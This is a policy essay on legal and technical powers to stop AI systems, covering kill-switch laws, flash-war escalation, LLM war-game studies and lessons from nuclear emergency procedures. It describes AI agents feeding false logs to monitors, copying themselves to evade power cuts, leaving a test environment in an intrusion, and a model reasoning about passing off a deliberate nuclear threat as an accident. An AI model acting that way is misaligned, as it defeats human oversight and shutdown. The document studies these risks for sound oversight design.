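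The EU requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop function. The company using the system and the people it assigns to oversee it decide when to use that function, and no public authority may use it. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

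In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could demand a shutdown that the system can't carry out. Because so many agencies can act, each could also leave the decision to another.

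Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, divides the responsibilities most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension or recall.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the means to stop their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to stop a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. They cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger, but Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone disclosed the intrusion.

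The bill covers an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year.

An emergency order requires a "covered incident", which can be any of the following:

- an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
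- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model

The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determine that an incident had occurred, and order a proportionate response. The department would also have to consider requiring companies to maintain measures such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

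An order based on deaths or damage would come too late to prevent them, because the incident must already have happened. The other triggers are more useful, since a model can hide its actions from a monitor well before it hurts anyone. But the evidence would mostly be in the company's own records, and the bill gives the company 15 days to report it. The official could therefore learn of an emergency two weeks late, which limits the usefulness of the power to stop the system.

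The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July intrusion began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Anadolu Agency also doubts that the intrusion would have triggered the law. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion would not apply, because the bill's definition of adversarial testing requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and officials should not have to settle that argument during an attack.

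Homeland Security could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The larger fine would be ruinous for a company that earns the minimum $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. For a company that earns $36.5 billion a year, it would be a fifth of daily revenue. The department could impose the fines only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, though it could also ask the Attorney General to sue over a violation that was about to occur.

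Compared with the June directive, the bill would settle much more in advance, but not everything:

| | June 2026 directive | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two officials |
| Evidence | A demonstrated bypass; no published finding | A determination that a covered incident has occurred |
| What stops | Foreign nationals' access to two models | Anything from one user's access to the whole system |
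| How long | Not public | No limit stated |
| Review | No process made public | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
| Resuming | In stages, once a new filter blocked the bypass | No rule |

The bill is therefore a delegated emergency authority, and leaves nearly all of the assessment and decision until the emergency.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

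The AI Kill Switch Act was still before the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership and his party takes control of both chambers.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, but would let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the subject. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would add delay. The bill has not become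 law. Because companies would control the switch, the bill would help least when a company hesitates over the expense of stopping its model, and most when a company wants to stop its model but can't.

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. An executive order can direct state agencies, but forcing developers to install a switch would probably take a new law. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to state beforehand under what conditions they would do it. The requirement to state conditions beforehand is closer to a pre-authorized response than anything in the federal bill.

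*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may act faster than Congress after the November elections. If several states created their own powers to stop AI systems, a company might receive conflicting orders about the same model, as the pilots at Überlingen did from the controller and TCAS.

### Why cutting the power would be slow

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut power to an AI system, even if officials decided that it had escaped control and that cutting its power was necessary. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be a court order.

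They consider a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify, rather than a civilizational emergency in which officials might simply ignore legal obstacles. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data center. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

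The AI Kill Switch Act might not apply to this agent, because a mid-sized firm would probably earn less than $500 million from it. The original developer might be large enough for the law to apply, but its license gives it no control over the adapted model or the computers. Homeland Security could order the developer to stop, but the agent would keep running.

Cutting grid power might not stop the agent either. In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Running a model also requires far less computing power than training it, so the places where an escaped copy could run are smaller, more numerous and harder to find. If the agent can move to new computers faster than people can find it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

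A capable system could also cause several of these failures at once by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown and breaking into the computers that would carry it out. The layers in the first table are therefore poor backups for one another.

Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. This seems right about electricity, but the Kill Switch Act does address how to carry out a decision at the model layer. It requires companies to keep the means to stop a system and lets officials inspect whether they have complied.

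### Abuse, collateral damage and attacks on the switch

An official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so, perhaps because its chatbot criticizes the government. The bill's definition of loss of control makes this easier, since chatbots often do things their developers did not intend. An episode like Grok's might qualify as loss of control, although the response would have to be proportionate.

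The bill's safeguards are a report to Congress and review by a court. A company would have to obey the order while it appealed. This is reasonable, because an order that lapsed as soon as the company objected would be useless in an emergency. But the bill sets no deadline for the court. A better protection might be to have the order expire after a short period, such as seven days, unless a judge approves an extension. Officials could then act quickly without also deciding how long the system stays off.

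Paul worried about collateral damage and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. The Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold would spare most such products, but any that ran on a covered model would stop when the model did. Homeland Security would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules on shutdown capability. The bill requires only that an actual order be proportionate to the incident, and does not mention the harm that the stop itself could do.

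Moving customers to an earlier version of the model is the most promising answer, because a false trigger would then do less harm. It works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault and someone has checked beforehand that the prescription software runs on it.

Hackers, hostile governments and rival AI systems might all want to use a shutdown mechanism. Anadolu Agency explains that under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have no direct access to the companies' servers, so there would be no central switch to take over. Companies that run their own models can already turn them off, so requiring them to keep that ability creates little new danger. A forged order is a more realistic risk, because a company with 90 minutes to comply has little time to check whether an order is genuine. It should agree with officials beforehand on a way to confirm orders without relying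 on email.

Other designs would be more exposed to attack. Perez describes proposals for AI chips that stop working unless someone periodically renews their license key. Letting the key expire would stop an escaped system that needed those chips, even if nobody could find it. But an attacker who disabled the office that issues the keys could also stop hospitals' systems.

### Letting a system start again

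Like most existing provisions, the Kill Switch Act does little to address when a stopped system may resume. If the Secretary doesn't answer a company's petition within five days, the petition counts as rejected and the system stays off. This default is safe after a real loss of control, but after a false alarm it lets losses grow without anyone having to defend keeping the system off.

The June case suggests a better starting point, because Anthropic had a specific fault to fix and people could test whether the new filter blocked the demonstrated bypass. That test did not prove that no other bypass existed, but requiring proof that the model was safe might have kept it offline indefinitely. The equivalent condition would be harder to meet for an agent that had copied itself, since someone would have to confirm that no copies were still running.

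Whoever decides will need evidence from before the stop. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and China's 2026 rules for humanlike chatbots require providers to store records when they limit or stop a service because of a major security threat. Cutting the power to stop a system can destroy the logs that would show what went wrong. The preserved weights also need protection, since anyone who steals them can restart the model without permission.

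An emergency order could include the conditions for resuming use from the beginning. For example, it might keep a model off until an outside evaluator has reproduced the fault and confirmed the repair, then limit access to selected testers for a week before general access returns. The order would still need a rule for what happens if the evaluator runs late. A sensible compromise would restore ordinary text answers automatically after a fixed period but keep the model's access to the internet and other tools off until a named official approved it.

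## Preparing for rivals whose responses are also automatic

When a government orders a company to stop an AI system, both answer to the same courts. Rival states have no such authority above them, and each may have prepared its own automatic responses. A response that works well alone can then cause harm by triggering the other side's system. Differences between stock exchanges' rules for slowing trading probably deepened the crash of May 2010, even though the exchanges weren't hostile to each other.

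Suppose two countries, A and B, have each written sensible rules for their air defenses:

| Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| A's radar wrongly reports an aircraft near the border | A puts its missile batteries on alert |
| A's batteries go on alert | B moves its launchers out of their bases, where an attack could destroy them |
| B's launchers leave their bases | A sends armed drones to patrol the border |
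| A's drones come within five miles of the border | B shoots one down |
| B shoots down a drone | A strikes the battery that fired |

None of these rules is unreasonable. If B left its launchers in their bases during a real attack, it would lose them. But together the rules turn a radar error into an air strike in five steps. Planners in either country could test their own rules thoroughly without discovering this, because the problem arises only when the two sets of rules interact, and B's are probably secret.

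### Flash wars

The defense analyst Paul Scharre calls this kind of runaway escalation a *flash war*, by analogy with stock market flash crashes. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he argues that armed forces want autonomous weapons because the side that reacts faster has an advantage. But if the fighting moves faster than commanders can follow, an accident could start an escalation that they can't stop. Regulators use circuit breakers to contain flash crashes, but no similar mechanism exists on the battlefield.

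The comparison with markets holds in one important respect. Actions that make sense individually can be disastrous in combination. Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* that an AI system built to win battles may find escalation the best move every time, just as selling is the best move for each investor in a falling market. They doubt that human approval would prevent this, because a commander with a few minutes to answer a warning of invasion can't verify it and will tend to approve whatever the system recommends.

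The main difference is that an exchange can stop all its traders at once, while a commander can stop only one side and may lose the battle by doing so. A missile strike also can't be undone, whereas exchanges canceled the worst trades of May 2010 afterwards. And a crash tends to limit itself because low prices attract buyers, but an army's weakness may encourage another attack.

In other ways war is slower than trading. Missiles take minutes to arrive and ships take days, so people often have some time to intervene. The comparison probably fits cyberattacks best, since they can take effect within seconds.

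### Evidence from games

In 2020 the research institute RAND reported on a war game about a future crisis in East Asia in which the armed forces relied heavily on autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, which suggests that leaders may loosen their control when doing so is most dangerous. But this was a single exploratory game, and people had to guess how the machines would behave.

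In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, language-model agents ran eight countries, and arms races developed quickly even from neutral starting conditions, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that violent and nuclear actions were rare. The models were of GPT-4's generation, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

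In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

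Accidents happened in 86% of the games. After a nuclear-level action, which could be a threat, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. In one of those two, its orders described strikes "strictly limited to military targets".

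Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of games without one. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. The design also favors escalation, because accidents could only increase the level of force and some storylines included a warning that the models' opportunity might not come again.

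In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a much simpler experiment that varied one condition at a time. In 320 games, four models chose each round between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking a passive opponent and worst by doing nothing while under attack.

| Condition (80 games each) | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
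| Two players, who don't know how many rounds there are | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players, who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players, who can send each other messages | 42.5% |

A third player adds another chance for somebody to attack. I estimate that this could raise the rate from 65% to as much as 79% even if no player became more aggressive. So the experiment is weak evidence that larger groups make each member more nervous, but the total risk rises either way.

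A particular model's choices are also hard to predict. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the same question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed on only 43% of these prompts. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

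These are single multiple-choice decisions, and no government has said it would let a chatbot make them. The inconsistency still matters to anyone who plans to rehearse against a copy of a rival's AI system, because one rehearsal would reveal little about what the system will do next time.

### A chain reaction in numbers

A simplified illustration shows why the number of rivals matters. Suppose n systems watch each other, and each automatic action provokes each of the other n − 1 systems to act with probability q. On average, one action then leads directly to R further actions, where

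R = (n − 1) × q

If R is below 1, the chain tends to die out, and a false trigger causes 1 / (1 − R) actions on average, including the first. If R is above 1, the chain can keep growing indefinitely. The table uses q = 0.3.

| Systems | R | Average actions per false trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.2 | No limit; about 40% of chains never die out |

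Each system is as cautious in the last row as in the first, so an owner whose system proves safe in a test against one rival has learned little about how it will behave among four. With five systems, R stays below 1 only if q is below 0.25.

In the model, every system notices every action, q is the same for every pair and never changes, and the systems react independently. Nobody intervenes or runs out of weapons. Real forces do run out, which would end the chain, though perhaps only after enormous damage. But q would probably rise as the fighting got worse. Nobody has measured q for real military systems, so these figures don't show how likely a flash war is.

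If each of the five systems may act automatically only once, and a person must approve anything further, a false trigger leads to at most five actions, and about 3.1 on average. This cap also works if only one of the five owners adopts it. Once that system has used its one response, the other four have an R of 0.9, so the chain tends to die out.

However, a capped system stops defending its owner after the first attack, and a rival could use up the cap with a decoy. A cap therefore suits counterattacks better than missile defense, which has to continue for as long as missiles arrive and provokes the other side less. Because a cap limits only the number of responses, a separate limit is needed on how severe each one can be.

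### When a rival triggers the response on purpose

The error test assumes that false alarms happen by accident and at a steady rate, but a rival that knows the trigger can set off the alarm when it chooses or prevent it from going off.

If a country's cyber defense responds automatically only when intrusion attempts reach 1,000 an hour, a rival can make 900 an hour indefinitely without triggering it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a battlefield circuit breaker could favor an aggressor who takes territory without tripping it. A second threshold for the monthly total would help, as would leaving people free to respond to activity below the threshold.

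A rival may also want to trigger the response if it uses up resources or reveals information. In June 1982 Israel flew decoy drones toward Syrian air-defense batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The Syrians switched on their radars and fired at the decoys. This showed Israeli forces where the batteries were and left many batteries without loaded missiles when the real attack came. An automatic system with a published trigger would presumably have been easier to fool than the people operating those batteries.

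Faking the signal is even more dangerous, because the response may hit someone who did nothing. An attacker could route a cyberattack through another country's computers so that an automatic counterattack strikes that country. Cold War strategists worried about a similar danger called *catalytic war*, in which a third party starts a war between two others. If several AI systems are competing, more parties could gain from provoking a conflict between others. Using an AI model to judge whether an alarm is real may not help much, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate the most advanced models.

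A rival could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, or an accident as deliberate. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote in its reasoning that its opponent didn't know an earlier escalation had been accidental, and that this might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

The best protection is probably a response that doesn't depend on who is responsible. For example, a hospital network under attack can cut its own outside connections without identifying the attacker. A counterattack requires reliable evidence about its target. A rival might still want to force the hospital offline, so even disconnecting should be brief and cause little disruption.

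### Publishing the trigger or keeping it secret

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat deters only if the other side believes it. In Payne's summary of his view, that belief depends partly on communicating resolve and partly on limiting one's own future options. An automatic response that nobody can call off limits those options severely, so a rival has no reason to hope that leaders will lose their nerve.

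The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system, to make nuclear retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. It kept the system secret, so Perimeter, like Eisenhower's secret instructions, couldn't deter an attacker who didn't know about it. But it may have made a hasty launch less likely, since Soviet leaders who trusted it had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

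Publishing a trigger can also reassure a rival. In the example of the two countries, B might have left its launchers where they were if it had known that A's batteries go on alert after any unidentified radar contact. If the trigger is secret, B could cross the threshold by accident, which neither side wants. The argument for secrecy is that it makes the trigger harder to exploit.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish which kinds of acts trigger the response and how far it can go, but keep the exact numbers and the sensors secret. A rival could then avoid those acts but could not safely go right up to the limit. This resembles what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, in which the other side faces a growing risk rather than a definite line.

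The upper limit on an automatic response may deserve as much publicity as the threat. When Payne had Claude play against itself, both sides found the other's threats highly credible, and they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 also found its copy credible, but that game lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling. One game per model is only suggestive, but the results fit the idea that credibility calms a rival only if the rival expects restraint.

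Published triggers can be hard to relax. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines leaders who program ever stricter "red lines" into their drone forces to look tough during negotiations. Reversing this later is difficult and looks weak at home, and the tightened rules eventually cascade into a global war. The scenario is speculative. An expiry date on each rule would make it less likely, because leaders could let a rule lapse without announcing a retreat.

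### Shared halts and hotlines

Brown and colleagues propose using a treaty to supply the missing central authority. Every military AI system would contain a circuit breaker tied to a measure of escalation. The measure might combine the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If it rose too fast, all sides' systems would pause or scale back offensive action, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

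The international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons has been cited as a precedent for overseeing automated military systems. But software would be harder to verify than chemical stockpiles, which inspectors can count, because an army could change its software the day after an inspection. Each side would also have reason to dispute the measurements during a war. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes that there is no global agreement on military AI.

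Two rivals could start with a limited agreement that certain systems will hold fire for ten minutes after an unexplained clash. The systems could still shoot down incoming missiles during the pause, which would end early if either side saw the other still attacking. Nobody would have to inspect any software, because each side could judge the other by its actions.

Such a pause would also make a hotline useful. A telephone call can't interrupt a chain of events that lasts seconds, but ten minutes may be enough for one side to explain that a drone malfunctioned.

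In Chupilkin's games, letting players send messages reduced the rate of attack from 65% to 42.5%, although a player could promise peace and attack anyway. Nearly all the attacks came in the first round, before either player could have read a message, so most of the benefit must have come from knowing that the channel existed, or perhaps from the hint of cooperation in the instructions. If the first explanation also applies to governments, which is far from certain, a hotline should be in place well before a crisis.

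### The US–China incident channel

The US and China first held high-level talks on AI dangers in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the conversation to US export controls. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks about an emergency channel resumed in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries.

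In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI".

The announcements didn't define an incident or say who would answer calls on each side, and commentators were still asking both questions in mid-November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for a call was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expected the governments to focus on serious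 physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer calls, but the governments would first talk after the damage had occurred.

The channel was still unfinished in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries "are establishing" it, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". If both sides kept to this, it would rule out the worst kinds of flash war, but it is unclear whether a cyber counterattack counts as major. Neither government seems to have announced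 by early December that the channel was working. The two presidents were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even a working channel could be too slow. Triolo points out that each government would first need a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents. If the target in July had been a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, US officials would have had nothing useful to tell Beijing until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and Beijing might have assumed the attack was deliberate.

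The channel could also close when the countries most need it. China suspended military talks on maritime safety in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The governments could agree in advance to keep the AI channel open during other disputes, though neither could force the other to answer.

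They could also authorize the first message beforehand. A duty officer in either country might have standing permission to report that an AI system from that country may have broken into the other's networks, state that the government did not order the intrusion, and list the connections to block. The officer could send this on suspicion, without waiting for the investigation or a minister's approval. The other side would have to treat the denial with some caution, since a government behind a real attack would send the same message, but it could check the listed connections immediately.

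## Writing responses for events nobody foresaw

A duty officer can have standing permission to warn another country about an AI intrusion because someone thought of that emergency beforehand. Every pre-authorized response has the form "if C happens, do A". The drafters have to describe C so that a person or machine can recognize it later, which they can't do for an event nobody has thought of.

People often prefer short contracts because the distant future is harder to anticipate. They expect something to happen that they can't yet describe. Dekel and two coauthors (1998) point out that an unforeseen event can't be defined as one that people believe has no chance of happening, because people who believed that would see no drawback to leaving the event out of a contract.

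Drafters who know their list is incomplete might add a line such as "in any other emergency, take the necessary steps", but this is a standard rather than a rule, and interpreting it takes time.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) argue in *More is Less* that adding an event to a contract's list leaves less to dispute if that event occurs, but can make negotiation harder if an unlisted event occurs. For example, suppose a company promises a customer spare computers at cost after an earthquake. After a flood, the customer will probably expect the same price, while the company may answer that it promised this only for earthquakes. If the contract hadn't mentioned earthquakes, they might have agreed sooner.

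### Measuring the condition instead of naming the cause

A symptom-based trigger, such as the one for a trading halt, doesn't have to specify a cause. The nuclear industry has taken this approach further than most industries because operators once misdiagnosed an accident.

On 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators saw a high water level in a connected tank, concluded that the system was too full, and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Part of the core melted. The President's Commission found that mechanical faults started the accident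 and human errors made it much worse.

Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, explains that under the procedures of the time, workers had to diagnose the cause before they could tell which steps to follow. Even after a correct diagnosis, the procedures gave little help if the equipment they required was broken.

The procedures that replaced them direct operators to protect a few basic functions. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, staff repeatedly check six of these, including whether the chain reaction has stopped, the core is cool enough and the reactor contains enough water. If thermometers above the core read more than 1,200°F (about 650°C), operators abandon the procedure they are following and get water into the core. They do this whether a pipe has broken, a valve has stuck or something nobody imagined has happened.

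The newer procedures also let operators cut back emergency cooling only under certain conditions, including that the water is safely below its boiling point. At Three Mile Island, the water in the reactor began to boil within minutes. Operators following this rule would have left the pumps on, even without finding the stuck valve.

In December 1982, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US plants, required every plant to submit a plan for upgrading its emergency procedures. It began auditing the results in 1984, according to the NRC's *Task HF4*. Plants still relied partly on diagnosis. Slides from March 1984 in the NRC's archive show one set of procedures for the best recovery from an event and another for restoring the basic functions. The slides set the goal of covering "all conceivable events" with a probability above one in 100 million. Nobody can estimate the probability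 of an event they haven't conceived of, so this goal can't include such events. If the procedures cover them anyway, it is because the second set does not mention causes.

No commercial reactor in the US has melted down since 1979. This is weak evidence for the new procedures, because such accidents are rare and plants improved their training and equipment at the same time.

The main limitation is that different accidents can look alike. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a 1983 report by Wood-Leaver and Associates for the NRC, warns that operators who watch only a few functions may therefore reach an ambiguous diagnosis and respond ineffectively. For example, pressure in the reactor falls both when a cooling pipe leaks and when a steam pipe breaks and the reactor cools too fast. Pumping in cold water is right for the leak, but too much of it after a steam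 pipe break can strain the reactor vessel. The report proposes working through possible accident sequences in advance to check that the guidance leads to the right action in each one, though this covers only sequences that someone can think of.

Measurements also require working instruments. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded the backup generators and much of the other electrical equipment. Operators of reactors 1 and 2 lost nearly all their instruments. Workers used car batteries to restore some readings, but a gauge at reactor 1 then showed water above the fuel when, by later estimates, the fuel had already started to melt. A symptom-based procedure can handle an unforeseen cause only if the instruments still work, and an AI system might tamper with them.

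### Deciding who decides

Drafters who can't describe an event can still settle who will decide how to respond to it. Economists study this problem through *incomplete contracts*, which leave some events out. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) explains that the parties may be unable to describe an event in enough detail for a court to verify later that it occurred.

In Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1990), whoever owns a machine may decide how to use it in every case that no contract or law covers. Economists call this power *residual control*. One sentence is enough to give someone this power, however many events it covers.

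Residual control also affects how well people prepare. The Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on Oliver Hart's work includes a simple model of this. Suppose a town hires a workshop to build a mobile pump, and neither can specify what would make the pump good in a flood unlike any before it. Careful work costs the workshop an extra $35,000.

| | Basic work | Careful work |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the town | $100,000 | $150,000 |
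| Value to the next-best buyer | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Price if the workshop owns the pump | $80,000 | $120,000 |

Careful work is worthwhile because it adds $50,000 to the pump's value to the town. But if the town owns the pump and pays a fixed fee, the workshop earns nothing extra for it. If the workshop owns the pump, the two bargain once it is finished. With equal bargaining power, they agree on the average of the pump's value to the town and its value elsewhere, so careful work raises the price by $40,000, which is more than it costs. Workshop ownership doesn't always solve the problem. If careful work added only $10,000 to the pump's value elsewhere, the price would rise by $30,000, which is less than the work costs, so the workshop wouldn't do it.

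The bargaining in this model takes time, which a town in the middle of a flood doesn't have. The workshop could also hold out for more money while the water rises. One solution would be to let the workshop own the pump but give the town the right to take it in a flood and settle the price afterwards.

Control can also change hands automatically. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), Kaplan and Strömberg examined 213 venture capital investments and found that investors often gain control of a company if it performs badly, while founders keep more control if it does well. The contract doesn't have to specify why the company might do badly or what the investors should do about it. An emergency plan could similarly transfer control of a data center from its operator to a named official if the operator fails to stop unexplained traffic within an hour.

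Residual control is of little use to someone who lacks the means to exercise it. For example, the Swiss regulator's plan for Credit Suisse needed loans from the central bank. Whoever holds residual control may also have interests of their own, as when an operator earns income from keeping a system running.

### Delegating a purpose

Drafters can influence the person who decides by stating their goal. In *command by intent*, a commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation, the result it should produce and the limits they must respect, and lets them choose the method. If the situation changes and they can't reach the commander, they can drop the original plan and still serve its purpose.

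Before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Admiral Horatio Nelson gave his captains a plan of attack. He expected smoke and confusion to hide his signals, so he added that a captain who couldn't see or understand them would not go far wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. The British captured or destroyed 18 of the 33 opposing ships and lost none of their own. Nelson's instruction worked largely because British crews were better at close-range gunnery, so fighting close was a good choice in nearly any situation. A weaker fleet could have followed the same instruction and lost.

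The delegate may also misunderstand the purpose or the limits. In September 1914, during the Battle of the Marne, the German chief of staff Helmuth von Moltke sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch to visit the armies in France. Hentsch told the First Army to retreat and said he had full authority to give that order. Moltke had given Hentsch his instructions orally, and people argued for years about what those instructions were. An official inquiry in 1917 concluded that Hentsch hadn't exceeded his authority. If Moltke had written down when Hentsch could order a retreat, the First Army's staff could have checked the order against those instructions.

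Incentives can lead delegates away from a purpose even when they understand it. The Nobel Prize paper describes a model in which an employee has several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others. In one field experiment, teachers who earned bonuses for their students' test scores spent more time on test preparation, but there was little sign that they taught the subject better or more. In Chinese factories, bonuses for output raised output but lowered quality.

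Suppose a cloud company tells its engineers to "protect customers" in an emergency but bases their bonuses on uptime. The engineers will be inclined to interpret that as keeping the service on. Judging by the model, weakening the rewards is better than refining the wording, so the company could leave emergency downtime out of the bonus calculation.

### Preparing means without fixing their use

Much of what people need in one emergency is also useful in others. A town can buy a generator, train people to run it and set aside money for fuel without deciding which emergency it is for. Suppose 50 kinds of emergency each had a 0.2% chance of occurring in a given year, and the generator would save $5 million in any of them. It would then save an average of $500,000 a year. A tool that saved the same amount in only one kind of emergency would save an average of $10,000 a year. The town doesn't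 have to identify all 50 kinds, but it does need some idea of how often it loses power.

During the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the plant had equipment that could help, but nobody had the authority and responsibility to use it in an unexpected way. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007, the operating company had stationed fire engines at Fukushima Daiichi for fighting fires. On the afternoon of the disaster, the plant's superintendent suggested using them to pump water into the reactors. Japan's official investigation committee found that the accident plans did not mention this use, so no team considered it their job. Pumping did not begin until early the next morning.

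After Three Mile Island, the NRC set criteria for data displays and support centers that would help control-room staff in an emergency. In March 2012 it ordered US plants to be able to keep their fuel cool after losing all alternating-current power, without requiring them to predict which disaster would cause the loss. Plants bought portable pumps and generators, and the industry set up depots in Memphis and Phoenix that can send more equipment to any plant within 24 hours.

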